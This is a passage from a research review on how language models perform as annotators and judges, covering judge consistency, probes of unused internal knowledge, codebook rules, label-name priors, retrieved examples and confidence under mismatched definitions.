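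*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) measures the contradictions that such coarse judgements produce. A judge may score answer A higher than answer B but prefer B when it sees them together, or give them equal scores and still prefer one. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs with such a mismatch. Pairwise choices can also contradict each other, for example if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or if it ties A with B and B with C but not A with C. The non-transitivity ratio is the share of small groups of answers, here five per group, that contain at least one such contradiction.

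TrustJudge is a method for reducing both. To score a single answer, the judge uses a 100-point scale. The program averages the possible scores, weighted by the judge's normalised probabilities, and converts the result to the original scale. For a pairwise choice, the judge sees the answers in both orders, and the program adds up the probabilities of each outcome instead of comparing the final verdicts. Suppose the judge gives A 0.50, B 0.30 and a tie 0.20 in one order, and A 0.40, B 0.45 and a tie 0.15 in the other. The usual rule records a tie because the verdicts differ. TrustJudge chooses A because the sums are 0.90 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.35 for a tie.

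| Judge | Conflict ratio | Non-transitivity ratio (groups of five) | Agreement with reference choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Consistency improved much more than agreement with the human-verified reference choices, partly because of how the two are defined. If a judge gives two answers equal scores but prefers one of them when comparing the pair, that counts as a conflict. Averaged scores are rarely equal, so averaging removes some conflicts whether or not the new scores are better. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent but often wrong. G-Eval, an earlier method of averaging probabilities, had already achieved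 most of the gain in scoring, lowering Llama-3.1-70B's conflict ratio to 15.8%. For that judge, averaging on the 5-point scale and moving to a 100-point scale without averaging helped about equally (17.1% and 17.9%).

### Differences that a model encodes but does not use

A low d′ in a model's answers doesn't prove that the model failed to register the difference, because the information may be present in the network without affecting the answer.

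Researchers can test whether a model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences without prompting it for a judgement, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two versions of a sentence. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that prompted judgements were generally worse than these direct measurements, and concluded that a failed prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, likewise attribute some failures of small models to the extra demands of the question.

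Villuri and colleagues measured how much accuracy the small Qwen model lost at each step. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal vectors, to recognise valid conclusions, and tested it on types of argument it hadn't seen. The probe was right 89.8% of the time. Applying a fitted cut-off to the model's "YES" and "NO" scores gave 81.0% accuracy, and the model's actual answers were right 50% of the time. So accuracy fell about 9 points between the internal vectors and the output scores, and another 31 because the model's threshold was in the wrong place. The scores had a d′ of 1.72, which corresponds to about 80% accuracy with a neutral threshold, close to the result with the fitted cut-off.

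A new threshold doesn't always help, because a model can rank items backwards. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, Qwen3-4B with one option order ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, giving invalid ones more support than valid ones. Laubrock also found backwards rankings with ordinary labels. One test used true and false statements containing "not", such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six models before post-training. But one model, Apertus, gave answers with a d′ of −0.88, meaning that it tended to give false statements more support than true ones. Its main internal signal for truth seemed to track whether the city and country belonged together and to ignore the "not". After fine-tuning on example conversations, its answers reached the maximum d′ of 4.54.

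Post-training had the opposite effect on judgements of authorship, lowering d′ by 0.34 on average. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of two of the models and found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. Zhong and colleagues similarly suggested, but did not test, that ChatGPT missed small differences because it had received too little human feedback on them. Laubrock tested a similar idea for authorship by adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one model's fine-tuning data. This raised its d′ on separate newspaper texts from −0.06 to 2.18, but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on chat messages, where different features distinguish human from AI writing. Targeted training can thus change how a model uses what it encodes, but the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of text. Nobody has run this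 experiment on paraphrases.

Probe results need some caution because a probe learns from labels that the prompted model never sees. On Laubrock's chat messages, a classifier that used only word frequencies outperformed the typical probe (d′ of 1.73 versus 1.35). The probe's success shows that the distinguishing features were available, but not that the model had formed a judgement about them. The "YES" and "NO" scores are stronger evidence of a judgement because they come from the model itself.

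Similar failures can be seen in a commercial model from its answers alone. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a version of Claude had to choose between two candidates and separately answer two questions about the facts that should decide the choice. It answered both questions correctly for 76% of the items, but still chose wrongly on 19% of those. These errors made up 61% of all its wrong choices. Knowing the facts helped, since the error rate on the other items was about 40%, but it did not ensure that the model used them in the comparison.

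A model may also fail to use what it has learned from the prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave four open models a long list of them, ordered by a random walk between neighbouring squares. The models' internal vectors came to mirror the grid, with neighbouring words closer together. The researchers then added examples of a simple rule, such as matching each word with the one two squares below it, and asked for a new match. Even on the smallest grid, the models were right only about 40% of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75%. The models had encoded the grid and could often follow the rule, but mostly failed to combine the two. The task is artificial, but a model faces a similar problem when it has to infer an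 annotation convention from examples and apply it to a new text.

### How far written reasoning helps

Written reasoning can improve a model's ability to tell cases apart, not just move its threshold. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, Villuri and colleagues' small Qwen model got 90.2% right, well above the 81% that a better cut-off could achieve and about as accurate as the probe. ChatGPT's d′ on paraphrases also rose from 1.0 to 1.6 when the prompt asked for a step-by-step answer, though the sample was small.

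Reasoning often makes graded judgements worse. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, judges whose probabilities were averaged did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. This is probably because the reasoning determines the verdict before the score appears, so the probabilities no longer show how close the decision was. Wang and colleagues found that a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a conflict ratio of 58.8%, twice that of the ordinary Llama model of the same size. They suspect that training on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge, but they didn't test this.

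Lepori and colleagues also gave their task to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, reasoning models from 2025. Some of these did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Removing reasoning consistently hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro but sometimes helped the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash considerably. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, both made almost no mistakes.

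## Category rules that a prompt states incompletely

Some category schemes have far more rules than a short prompt can state. The manual for marking events in ACE 2005, a corpus of annotated English texts, is 77 pages long. Marking these events is the main example in *When Does In-Context Learning Fall Short and Why?* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) of a "specification-heavy" task, meaning one that takes ordinary people several hours to learn. For each event, annotators find the trigger, which is the word that most clearly expresses that the event happened, and assign it one of 33 types. The trigger is often the main verb, but the manual also has rules for more complicated sentences.

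Some of the types are hard to tell apart without the manual. A donation, for instance, is a "transfer money" event, which is a subtype of "transaction", one of the manual's eight broad groups. GPT-4 labelled 87% of transfer-money events "transaction". Someone who hadn't read the manual might well do the same, since a donation is a kind of transaction in the ordinary sense. Human annotators could look up the difference, but GPT-4 had only the names and a few examples.

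In other schemes, the rule depends on a single verb. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PLOVER, a scheme for coding political events. If an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the correct label is "threaten". Staging the strike is labelled "protest", and ending it after negotiations is labelled "yield". The label names alone are not enough to work out all three.

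### GPT-4 with a short prompt

In June 2023, Peng and colleagues tested GPT-4, ChatGPT, OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 and three open models on 18 tasks of this kind. Most prompts contained a short instruction, the category names and eight demonstrations. For ACE event detection, the researchers condensed the essentials of the task into about 200 tokens.

GPT-4 was usually the best of the six models, but on 10 of the 18 tasks its F1 was less than half that of the best tuned system. Almost all of those tuned systems had under a billion parameters. The table shows five of the tasks. Its last column gives the results after Peng and colleagues tuned FLAN-UL2, one of the open models, on each task's training data.

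| Task | GPT-4, prompted | Best earlier tuned system | FLAN-UL2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event detection (ACE 2005) | 33.7 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| Relation between two entities (TACRED) | 25.2 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Emotion (GoEmotions) | 31.8 | 46.0 | 55.1 |
| Five-level sentiment (SST-5) | 58.0 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Order of events in time (MATRES) | 59.0 | 84.0 | 35.9 |

GPT-4 nearly tied with the best tuned system on SST-5, where the names of the five levels make most of the task clear. It was furthest behind on TACRED, where it had to choose from several dozen relations with names like "org:parents" or answer that there was none. The tuned systems had the advantage of learning the annotators' rules from a full training set. These models are now more than three years old.

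### Missed words and missing rules

To find out why GPT-4 failed, Peng and colleagues read samples of 50 errors from seven of the tasks. They attributed about 56% of the errors to missed context. In one case, GPT-4 assigned the wrong type to "John Deere 435" although the text included the word "tractor". They attributed another 29% to misreading the category scheme, as with "transfer money". The remaining errors were mostly failures to follow the output instructions and mistakes in the gold labels.

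They then tested directly whether GPT-4 responded to small differences in wording. They took 50 items that it had answered correctly and changed as few words as possible to make a different answer correct. GPT-4 gave its old answer to 27 of the 50 edited items (a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 67%). For 18 of those 27, it also gave that answer when the researchers removed the text and asked, for example, only how two named entities were related. GPT-4 apparently based those 18 answers on prior knowledge of the names.

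This resembles ChatGPT's trouble with sentence pairs that differed in a number, and it is the paper's strongest evidence that the model was overlooking details. It probably overstates how often the model did so, because the researchers started from items that GPT-4 had answered correctly, which would include a disproportionate share that it could guess without reading the text.

The split between 56% and 29% is also less clear than it looks. An error counts as missed context only if the model had the rule that made the context important, and these prompts contained almost no rules. If a model labels a report that an activist ended his hunger strike as "protest", it may have overlooked the word "ended", or it may have taken the word into account but lacked the rule that PLOVER codes the end of a protest as "yield".

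Peng and colleagues made a modest attempt to supply the missing rules by replacing the bare category names with more detailed descriptions, which they tested on 100 items from each of five tasks. GPT-4's F1 rose from 31.2 to 36.9 on event detection but fell by 0.2 to 1.4 points on the other four tasks. They concluded that GPT-4 handled long texts poorly and that the missing rules would therefore be hard to supply in a prompt.

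The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Changes of about a point on 100 items could easily be chance, and the descriptions were not the full manuals. Peng and colleagues also point to DocRED, a task about relations across a whole document, where GPT-4's F1 fell from 35 to 5 as the texts grew from 20 to 200 words. But GPT-4 could easily read 200 words, so the longer documents were probably harder for other reasons, such as having more entities to relate.

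### The model, the prompt or the scoring

FLAN-UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, scored 0.5 on event detection with a prompt and demonstrations, and 70.5 after tuning. A related model with only 250 million parameters reached 62.2 after tuning, well above GPT-4's prompted score. Tuned FLAN-UL2 did worse than prompted GPT-4 on event relations in MATRES, but on most tasks it came close to the best earlier system or beat it, so a language model of this size can learn the distinctions.

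Peng and colleagues concluded that in-context learning was at fault, not the models. Their experiment can't quite establish that, because tuning both changes the weights and supplies thousands of labels from which the model can learn the rules that the prompt left out. Tuning would therefore improve a model that cannot follow long rules as well as one that was never given them.

A second experiment came closer to separating these effects. The researchers trained FLAN-UL2 on all but one of the tasks, then tested it on the held-out task with only an instruction. On FewNERD, which has 66 types of named entity, its F1 rose from 1.8 to 38.7. General practice with similar tasks, including practice in producing the expected output format, therefore helped a lot. On TACRED, the same training raised F1 only from 2.9 to 12.7, compared with 72.7 after tuning on TACRED itself.

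Part of the gap between prompted and tuned models comes from the scoring. Peng and colleagues compared the output with the gold answer as strings of text. If the gold trigger is "bankruptcy" and the model outputs "file for bankruptcy", it gets no credit, even if it names the right event type. Tuned systems learn such conventions from the labels.

Later studies that scored finding the trigger and naming its type separately give an idea of how much exact matching could matter. Srivastava and Yao (2025), in *Revisiting Prompt Optimization with Large Reasoning Models*, tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on ACE. With the initial prompt, it scored 39.3 for finding the exact trigger and 33.9 for also naming the right type, so most of the loss came from the first step. In *A Multi-Domain and Multi-Task Generative Framework with Explicit Task and Domain Conditioning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored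 40.8 and 34.2 on the same two measures on one event dataset, and only 6.3 and 2.0 on another. Some of these losses must be events that the models missed entirely, so the figures set only an upper limit on the effect of exact matching.

Exact matching explains little of the gap on TACRED, the widest in the table, because the prompt marks both entities and the model only has to pick a relation from a list.

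### Checking the rule behind each error

Tai and Li sort recurring disagreements between a model and the gold labels by their source: the model, the gold labels, a vague or contradictory rule that someone could clarify without changing the concept, or a question that only a new criterion would settle. They treat different gold labels on very similar texts as a problem with the labels. They rewrite a rule only when most of the five to ten texts they read for an error pattern show the same repairable defect. They then test the new wording on texts they did not use for the revision.

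The first application of the procedure used the open model Llama-3.3-70B and a codebook with 12 types of political violence in Pakistan. The model did worst on the category "other", recognising only 42% of those cases and labelling another 30% "assassination". The entry for "other" mainly described what the category was not. The entry for "assassination" was too broad, because it applied whenever "a body is found with bullet wounds or other marks of violence". That includes unexplained killings with no sign that anyone singled out the victim.

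The revised rules limit "assassination" to reports that indicate deliberate targeting, and they state when to use "other". On 1,045 new texts, the F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54 (95% interval for the gain: 0.03 to 0.19). The F1 for "riot" also rose, from 0.73 to 0.77, although Tai and Li had not edited its entry. The average F1 over all 12 categories barely changed, from 0.731 to 0.734, partly because the share of government attacks on civilians that the model labelled correctly fell from 33% to 26%.

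Tai and Li had deliberately left that last category alone because its gold labels were inconsistent. A report of police destroying four hideouts of a Taliban commander's group is labelled an attack on civilians, while a report of helicopter gunships destroying three militant hideouts is labelled an attack on armed groups. No clarification of the existing rule could reproduce both labels.

Tuning on the gold labels did not solve the problem with "other" either. On the texts that Tai and Li used to develop their revisions, a tuned Mistral-7B had a higher weighted F1 than Llama with the revised codebook (0.78 against 0.75), but a much lower F1 for "other" (0.23 against 0.57). The comparison favours Llama somewhat, since the new rules came from errors on those texts.

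The second codebook sorts statements about European Union summits according to whether they claim credit, share it, shift blame or merely describe. One clarification classed statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, but the general guidance allowed speakers to claim credit for future actions. Under the revised rule, such a statement is descriptive only if it credits no specific actor. On new texts, the F1 for shared credit rose from 0.59 to 0.65, and the average F1 over the four categories rose from 0.65 to 0.68, though the interval for the gain in the average starts at zero.

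People have trouble with this codebook too. Tai and Li cite an agreement of 0.78 among its original coders, who trained over several rounds while the codebook was being refined. Independent coders working from the published text, as a prompted model does, reached only about 0.43. Both figures are Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They come from different studies with different coders, so missing rules may not account for the whole difference.

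The effect of some repairs depends on the model. The new political-violence rules also helped a second model, Gemma-4-31B, raising its F1 for "other" by about 0.05. For the summit statements, Tai and Li added a rule based on Gemma's errors. It raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's average F1 by 0.035. A higher score after a revision may therefore mean only that the wording suits a particular model. As a stronger test, Tai and Li recommend having independent people apply the old and new versions.

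In *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), Halterman and Keith distinguish errors caused by an incomplete definition from errors in applying it. A better model reduces only the second kind. For example, the Pakistan codebook distinguishes a riot from a violent political demonstration, while CAMEO, as Halterman and Keith noted in their earlier paper, classifies both as "riot". If a prompt asks for riots without choosing between these definitions, a better model may count them more consistently but still use the wrong definition.

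### Newer models with the full guidelines

By 2026, prompts could hold much more of a manual, and the results were better than Peng and colleagues had expected. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, gave three reasoning models the original human guidelines for marking diseases, chemicals and other entities in medical abstracts. The table compares their F1 scores with a minimal prompt and with the guidelines. An entity counted as correct only if the model matched both its exact words and its type.

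| Dataset | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.46 → 0.73 | 0.40 → 0.63 | 0.31 → 0.55 |
| BC5CDR | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| BioRED | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.61 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.53 |

The guidelines helped in every case, and by far the most on NCBI Disease. Its categories include "modifier", for a disease name that only qualifies another noun, and "composite mention", for phrases like "breast and ovarian cancer". A model would be unlikely to guess these rules from the category names. BC5CDR has only two categories, "chemical" and "disease", and the model can learn most of what it needs from their names. This suggests that much of the low score on NCBI Disease was due to missing rules, more than to an inability to use them.

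Reasoning also helped the models apply the guidelines. On NCBI Disease, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.48 with minimal reasoning and 0.63 with the maximum. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model scored 0.29 and its reasoning model 0.55. GPT-5 gained less, from 0.69 at low effort to 0.73 at high.

The models still scored below tuned systems, which have reached about 0.92 on NCBI Disease and 0.89 on BioRED. Kim and colleagues caution that those results come from different test conditions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They also had the models compare their output with gold labels on ten documents and then revise the guidelines, which typically raised scores by only 0.01 to 0.03. The revisions fixed some recurring errors but introduced others, and ten documents can't contain every kind of difficult case.

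Srivastava and Yao used more labelled examples and got much larger gains from revised rules on ACE. They tested DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and had the models rewrite the instructions and event definitions after seeing errors on 120 examples. The hardest measure was whether a model also identified each event's participants, time and place and gave them the right roles. On 250 test passages, DeepSeek-R1's F1 on this measure rose from 16.0 to 43.8, and GPT-4.5's from 14.3 to 36.7.

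Many of the added rules specified the form of the answer, such as dropping the article from "the retailer" or giving the trigger as a single word. The models could presumably interpret the sentences well enough, but the original prompt didn't explain how ACE annotators marked the words. On the development set, rules written by o1 raised DeepSeek-R1's score for finding and classifying triggers from 33.9 to 66.7.

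Longer prompts did not always improve results. DeepSeek-R1 did best with the shortest prompt in its search, about 1,750 tokens. Srivastava and Yao also used only 10 of ACE's 33 event types, because in early trials the models could not properly handle a prompt covering all 33. Kim and colleagues had more success with complete guidelines, though for different tasks. Neither study put the whole 77-page ACE manual in a prompt, so how well a current model would follow it remains untested.

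Small models also gain from fuller rules, but they apply them less reliably. He, Brandt and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on PLOVER's 15 categories. The models' average macro-F1 was 0.46 with label names alone, 0.57 with short definitions, and 0.63 with examples and rules for difficult cases. When the models only had to separate cooperation from conflict, the same additions raised the average only from 0.89 to 0.91.

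An older system scored 0.82 on the 15 categories without training on labelled examples of the task. It turns the codebook into statements and uses an entailment model to test whether each follows from the text. A hand-built decision tree then settles questions such as whether an action was promised or carried out. For these small models, at least, having a program apply the rules in a fixed order worked better than putting them all in a prompt. A model may also apply a label's usual meaning instead of a clear definition, which the next section discusses.

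### Getting the unwritten rules out of experts

Even full guidelines contain only what someone thought to write down. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which two experts spent six months labelling transcripts of tutoring sessions, discussing disagreements and revising their codebook. Language models using the final version matched the experts' agreed labels only 57.8% of the time. Those labels came out of the same discussions as the codebook, so the low figure suggests that the experts were relying on distinctions they had not put into words, or that the models failed to apply what the experts had written.

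He, Zhou and colleagues looked for the gaps by having six different models label 6,595 utterances with the first draft of the codebook. They measured how much the models disagreed on each utterance:

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here p is the share of models choosing a given label, the sum runs over the labels chosen, and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if each chooses a different label. If six models split evenly between two labels, D is 1/2.585, or about 0.39.

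Experts then labelled some of the utterances with high disagreement and explained their reasons, and a language model turned these explanations into rules. The resulting codebook took a few additional hours of expert work, and with it the models' accuracy was 64.9%, seven percentage points higher than with the codebook that had taken six months. Asking the experts general questions about the categories instead led to an accuracy of at most 60.5%, perhaps because they answered without seeing the transcripts. Two automatic methods that revised the instructions without any expert labels made the models less accurate than they were with the first draft.

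Even with the best of these codebooks, about a third of the labels differed from the experts'. Some disagreement would remain with any model, because people also disagree about difficult texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found signs that ordinary coders, subject specialists and language models have the same difficulties interpreting texts and applying rules.

How well a model appears to perform can depend on which human coder it is compared with. For *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people independently sorted 88 software-engineering papers into 22 problem categories and agreed on 65.9% of them. A language model agreed with one person on 67.0% of the papers and with the other on 81.8%.

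## Whether the definition, the label name or the examples decide the answer

A model can correctly label a march "protest" by applying the codebook's definition, using its concept prior for the word, or copying the label of a similar example. Accuracy can't distinguish between these three processes. Which one the model used matters when a definition departs from ordinary usage, or when a researcher revises a definition but keeps the old label and examples.

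Halterman and Keith use the term "universal label assumption" for the idea that a model can classify texts correctly from the label names alone. They point out that earlier work with language models relied on it without stating it. Researchers test the assumption by making parts of the prompt conflict and checking which part the answers match.

### Tests that alter part of the codebook

Halterman and Keith devised seven tests of whether a model uses a codebook. Four need no gold labels. They check whether the model outputs only valid labels, matches definitions copied from the codebook to their labels, matches the codebook's own examples to their labels, and gives the same answers when the categories are reordered. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did well on the first three with the Pakistan codebook, so they could at least find a definition in the prompt. But reordering the categories changed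 some of their answers.

The other three tests need gold labels. In one, Halterman and Keith add a rule that a category does not apply if the document discusses elephants, and they add a sentence about elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only if both the rule and the sentence are present. To pass, it must answer correctly with the original and altered codebooks, each paired with the original and altered documents. Both models did poorly. The rule is arbitrary, so a model can't pass by relying on what it already knows about political violence.

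The last two tests target the label names. One replaces each name with a neutral one such as "LABEL_1", and the other attaches each name to a different definition. Both models did worse on both tests, so they had been relying partly on the names.

Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the codebook. Mistral-7B's weighted F1 was 0.53 with the full codebook, 0.29 with only the label names, and 0.20 with the names and definitions. These scores are hard to compare because both shorter prompts also lacked the closing reminder to output only a label, and leaving out that reminder alone reduced F1 to 0.42. Individual errors are easier to interpret. Mistral's first choice for a sentence in favour of education funding was "welfare", although the codebook entry for that label excludes education. It labelled another text "rally", a word that appears in the text's first sentence, although the text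 fitted the definition of "demonstration".

He, Brandt and colleagues ran similar tests on four small open models with PLOVER's 15 categories. Reversing the order of the entries in their fullest codebook changed 21.2% of the answers but only moved accuracy from 61.9% to 62.5%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the instability. The models' average weighted F1 was 0.52 with neutral names but only 0.08 with swapped names, so they could often work from the definitions when no familiar name conflicted with them.

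The 0.08 probably understates how much the models used the definitions, because He and colleagues renamed the labels only in the codebook entries. For instance, the definition of a protest was now labelled "mobilize", but the instructions above it still told the model to label certain cases "protest". A model that answered "protest" was following part of the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that their test cannot separate the effect of this conflict from the models' tendency to use familiar names.

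### An audit that reassigns every definition

Mishra and colleagues designed an audit that also shows what a model does when it fails to follow the new definitions. They give every definition in a codebook the label of a different category:

D_π = {(ℓ_π(j), d_j)}, with π(j) ≠ j for every j

Here d_j is the definition of category j, π is the rearrangement, and ℓ_π(j) is the label that the definition now carries. Suppose the definition of a riot now carries the label "assassination", and a human coder labelled a report "riot". If the model outputs "assassination", it matches the new definition. If it outputs "riot", it matches the original mapping. Any other valid label matches neither, and the researchers count unreadable answers separately.

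The three sets of texts were news reports of protests in the United States, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. Mistral-7B labelled 1,000 texts from each set under ten rearrangements. Llama-3.3-70B labelled 200 texts from each set under one rearrangement.

| Texts | Model | Matches new definition | Matches original mapping | Another label | Unreadable |
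|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | Mistral-7B | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| US protests | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 57.0% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Pakistan violence | Mistral-7B | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Pakistan violence | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 45.0% | 30.5% | 0% |
| Party manifestos | Mistral-7B | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |
| Party manifestos | Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0% |

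Both models matched the original mapping more often than the new definitions on all three sets. Mistral followed the new definitions little better than chance. Random guessing would match them 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of the time, because the codebooks have 8, 12 and 49 labels.

A model also needs to recognise the right category before it can output the category's new label. With the ordinary codebooks, Mistral's weighted F1 was only 0.64, 0.55 and 0.42, so it was unlikely to follow the new definitions anywhere near 100% of the time. On the Pakistan reports, its answers matched the original mapping only 21% of the time and matched neither mapping 65% of the time, so the contradictory definitions apparently disrupted its answers even though it mostly didn't follow them.

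Mishra and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the gold labels of each dataset and repeated the audit on the same texts. After tuning, the share of answers matching the original mapping rose in all six combinations of model and dataset, by between 4.6 and 29.4 percentage points. The share matching the new definitions rose reliably in only one combination, by 2.0 points, and fell in two. Scores with the ordinary codebook improved in all six.

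One would expect this, since every training example used the original mapping and the models never had to adapt to a changed definition. A tuned model may therefore keep applying the old categories after a researcher revises the codebook, even if its test scores are excellent.

### What retrieved examples contribute

A system can search a labelled collection for the texts most similar to the new one and put those in the prompt, instead of using the same demonstrations for every text. On the Pakistan development set, 20 retrieved examples raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 from 0.545 to 0.794.

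Most of that gain required no language model. Mishra and colleagues also ran a nearest-neighbour vote, which outputs the most common label among the retrieved examples. It scored 0.765, which accounts for 0.220 of the 0.249 gain, or 88%. Across the development and test sets for Pakistan and the party manifestos, the vote recovered between 74% and 93% of Mistral's gain. On the US protests, the gain was too small for this calculation to be reliable.

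When all the retrieved examples had the same label, the vote was at least as accurate as the models. The models were more useful when the examples had competing labels. On the quarter of Pakistan reports with the closest contest between the top two labels, Mistral was right 58% of the time and the vote 49%. When the prompt already included retrieved examples and label names, adding the codebook lowered Llama-3.3-70B's weighted F1 on the test sets by 0.03 for the manifestos and 0.05 for the US protests, and left it unchanged for the Pakistan reports.

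Mishra and colleagues then swapped two labels in the retrieved examples and left everything else unchanged. The table shows how many of the texts that a model had previously given either label switched to the other after the swap.

| Labels swapped in the examples | Llama-3.3-70B, examples only | Llama-3.3-70B, with original codebook | Mistral-7B, examples only | Mistral-7B, with original codebook |
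|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and environmentalism | 71% | 9% | 45% | 26% |
| Protest and rally | 69% | 20% | 64% | 44% |
| Assassination and terrorism | 89% | 79% | 70% | 65% |

Wrongly labelled examples changed many answers, and how well the codebook prevented this depended on the categories. A statement about pensions is clearly not about the environment, so the codebook gave Llama a clear basis for rejecting a wrong label. Assassination and terrorism overlap, so the codebook probably gave a weaker basis there. The codebook prompt also included a list of label names, which the examples-only prompt lacked, so the definitions may not explain the codebook's whole effect.

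Examples can also help a model adopt a new mapping between labels and definitions. When the researchers swapped the definitions of assassination and terrorism but left the old labels on the examples, Llama's weighted F1 against the new definitions was 0.39 on the Pakistan test set. Relabelling the examples to match raised it to 0.79, close to the 0.81 it reached with the original definitions and example labels. When every definition had a new label, relabelling the examples raised Mistral's F1 from about 0.02 to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset.

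So a model can use a label in a way that differs from its usual meaning, but a written definition alone is often too weak to make it do so. This fits the Bayesian account in the next section, in which examples are evidence that can outweigh a prior. The high scores after relabelling don't show that the models used the definitions, because a nearest-neighbour vote would also switch to the new labels. A researcher who revises a category therefore needs to relabel the stored examples too.

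Familiar names also made some conflicts worse. When the examples contradicted the swapped definitions of protest and rally, Llama scored 0.28 on the test set with the ordinary names and 0.45 with neutral identifiers. On the Pakistan reports, neutral identifiers raised its score only from 0.39 to 0.42, so the examples seem to have been the main obstacle there.

### When the model already has its own idea of the category

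A model's concept prior can differ from an ordinary definition. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) studied this in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* using toxic language, which datasets define differently. Some count only attacks on a person's identity, such as race or religion, while others include any insult. The researchers tested nine models, from Mistral-7B to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, on six datasets.

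The researchers asked each model to explain the concept in its own words, for instance what makes content toxic. They then used embedding models to measure how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Across the 54 pairs of model and dataset, accuracy tended to be higher when the explanation was closer to the definition. The partial correlation was 0.41 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.62), after removing average differences between datasets, because some datasets are harder than others. Three measures of whether a model had memorised the texts did not correlate positively with accuracy.

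A correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy (0.41 squared), so a close match suggests higher accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. The calculation also doesn't control for general differences between models. A more capable model might write a better explanation and label more accurately without one causing the other. Still, the check is easy to run because it requires only a definition and a few prompts. It could also be useful for safety judges, which may apply a fixed standard of harm that differs from the policy they are given.

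Casanova and colleagues also measured how often additional prompting changed an answer for better or worse:

rescue rate = P(correct with the longer prompt | wrong with zero-shot prompting)

corruption rate = P(wrong with the longer prompt | correct with zero-shot prompting)

Here the zero-shot prompt gave only the name of the task. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 texts right with that prompt. If a longer prompt corrects 70 of the 200 errors but makes the model get 40 of the 800 correct answers wrong, the rescue rate is 35%, the corruption rate is 5%, and accuracy rises from 80% to 83%. If the model got 70 of those answers wrong instead of 40, accuracy would stay at 80%.

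The overall rescue rate was 34.8%, so about two thirds of the errors remained. This rate doesn't measure how many errors a good prompt can fix, because Casanova and colleagues pooled prompts that had the right definition or helpful examples with prompts that had a definition from another dataset. Some of the remaining "errors" may also be correct answers that faulty gold labels marked as wrong, and a good prompt should not change those. But average accuracy suggests that better prompts helped only a little. The nine models averaged 80.3% with the task name alone, 82.0% with the right definition and 81.5% with four examples.

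A model that is easy to correct can also be easy to mislead. Mistral-Small-24B had the highest overall rescue rate (the share of wrong answers corrected), at 44.2%. When it applied one dataset's narrow definition of hate speech to the other datasets, its rescue rate was 73.7%, but its corruption rate (the share of right answers made wrong) was 21.0%. At its overall zero-shot accuracy of 78%, those rates would correct about 16 of every 100 answers and spoil about 16 others, changing about a third of the labels without improving accuracy.

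### Confidence under the wrong definition

Researchers sometimes ask a model to state its confidence and send the doubtful cases to a person. Casanova and colleagues had each model rate its confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. Longer prompts corrected 52% of the errors made with 60% to 70% confidence, but only 21% of those made with more than 90% confidence.

Repeated correction didn't overcome this. In a separate test with six of the models, the researchers added examples, then the right definition, and finally a request to reconsider, while showing each model its earlier answers and confidence. After all three steps, the models corrected 18.7% of their errors and only 8.5% of those made with above 90% confidence. Seeing their earlier answers may have made the models less likely to change them, but the researchers did not test that.

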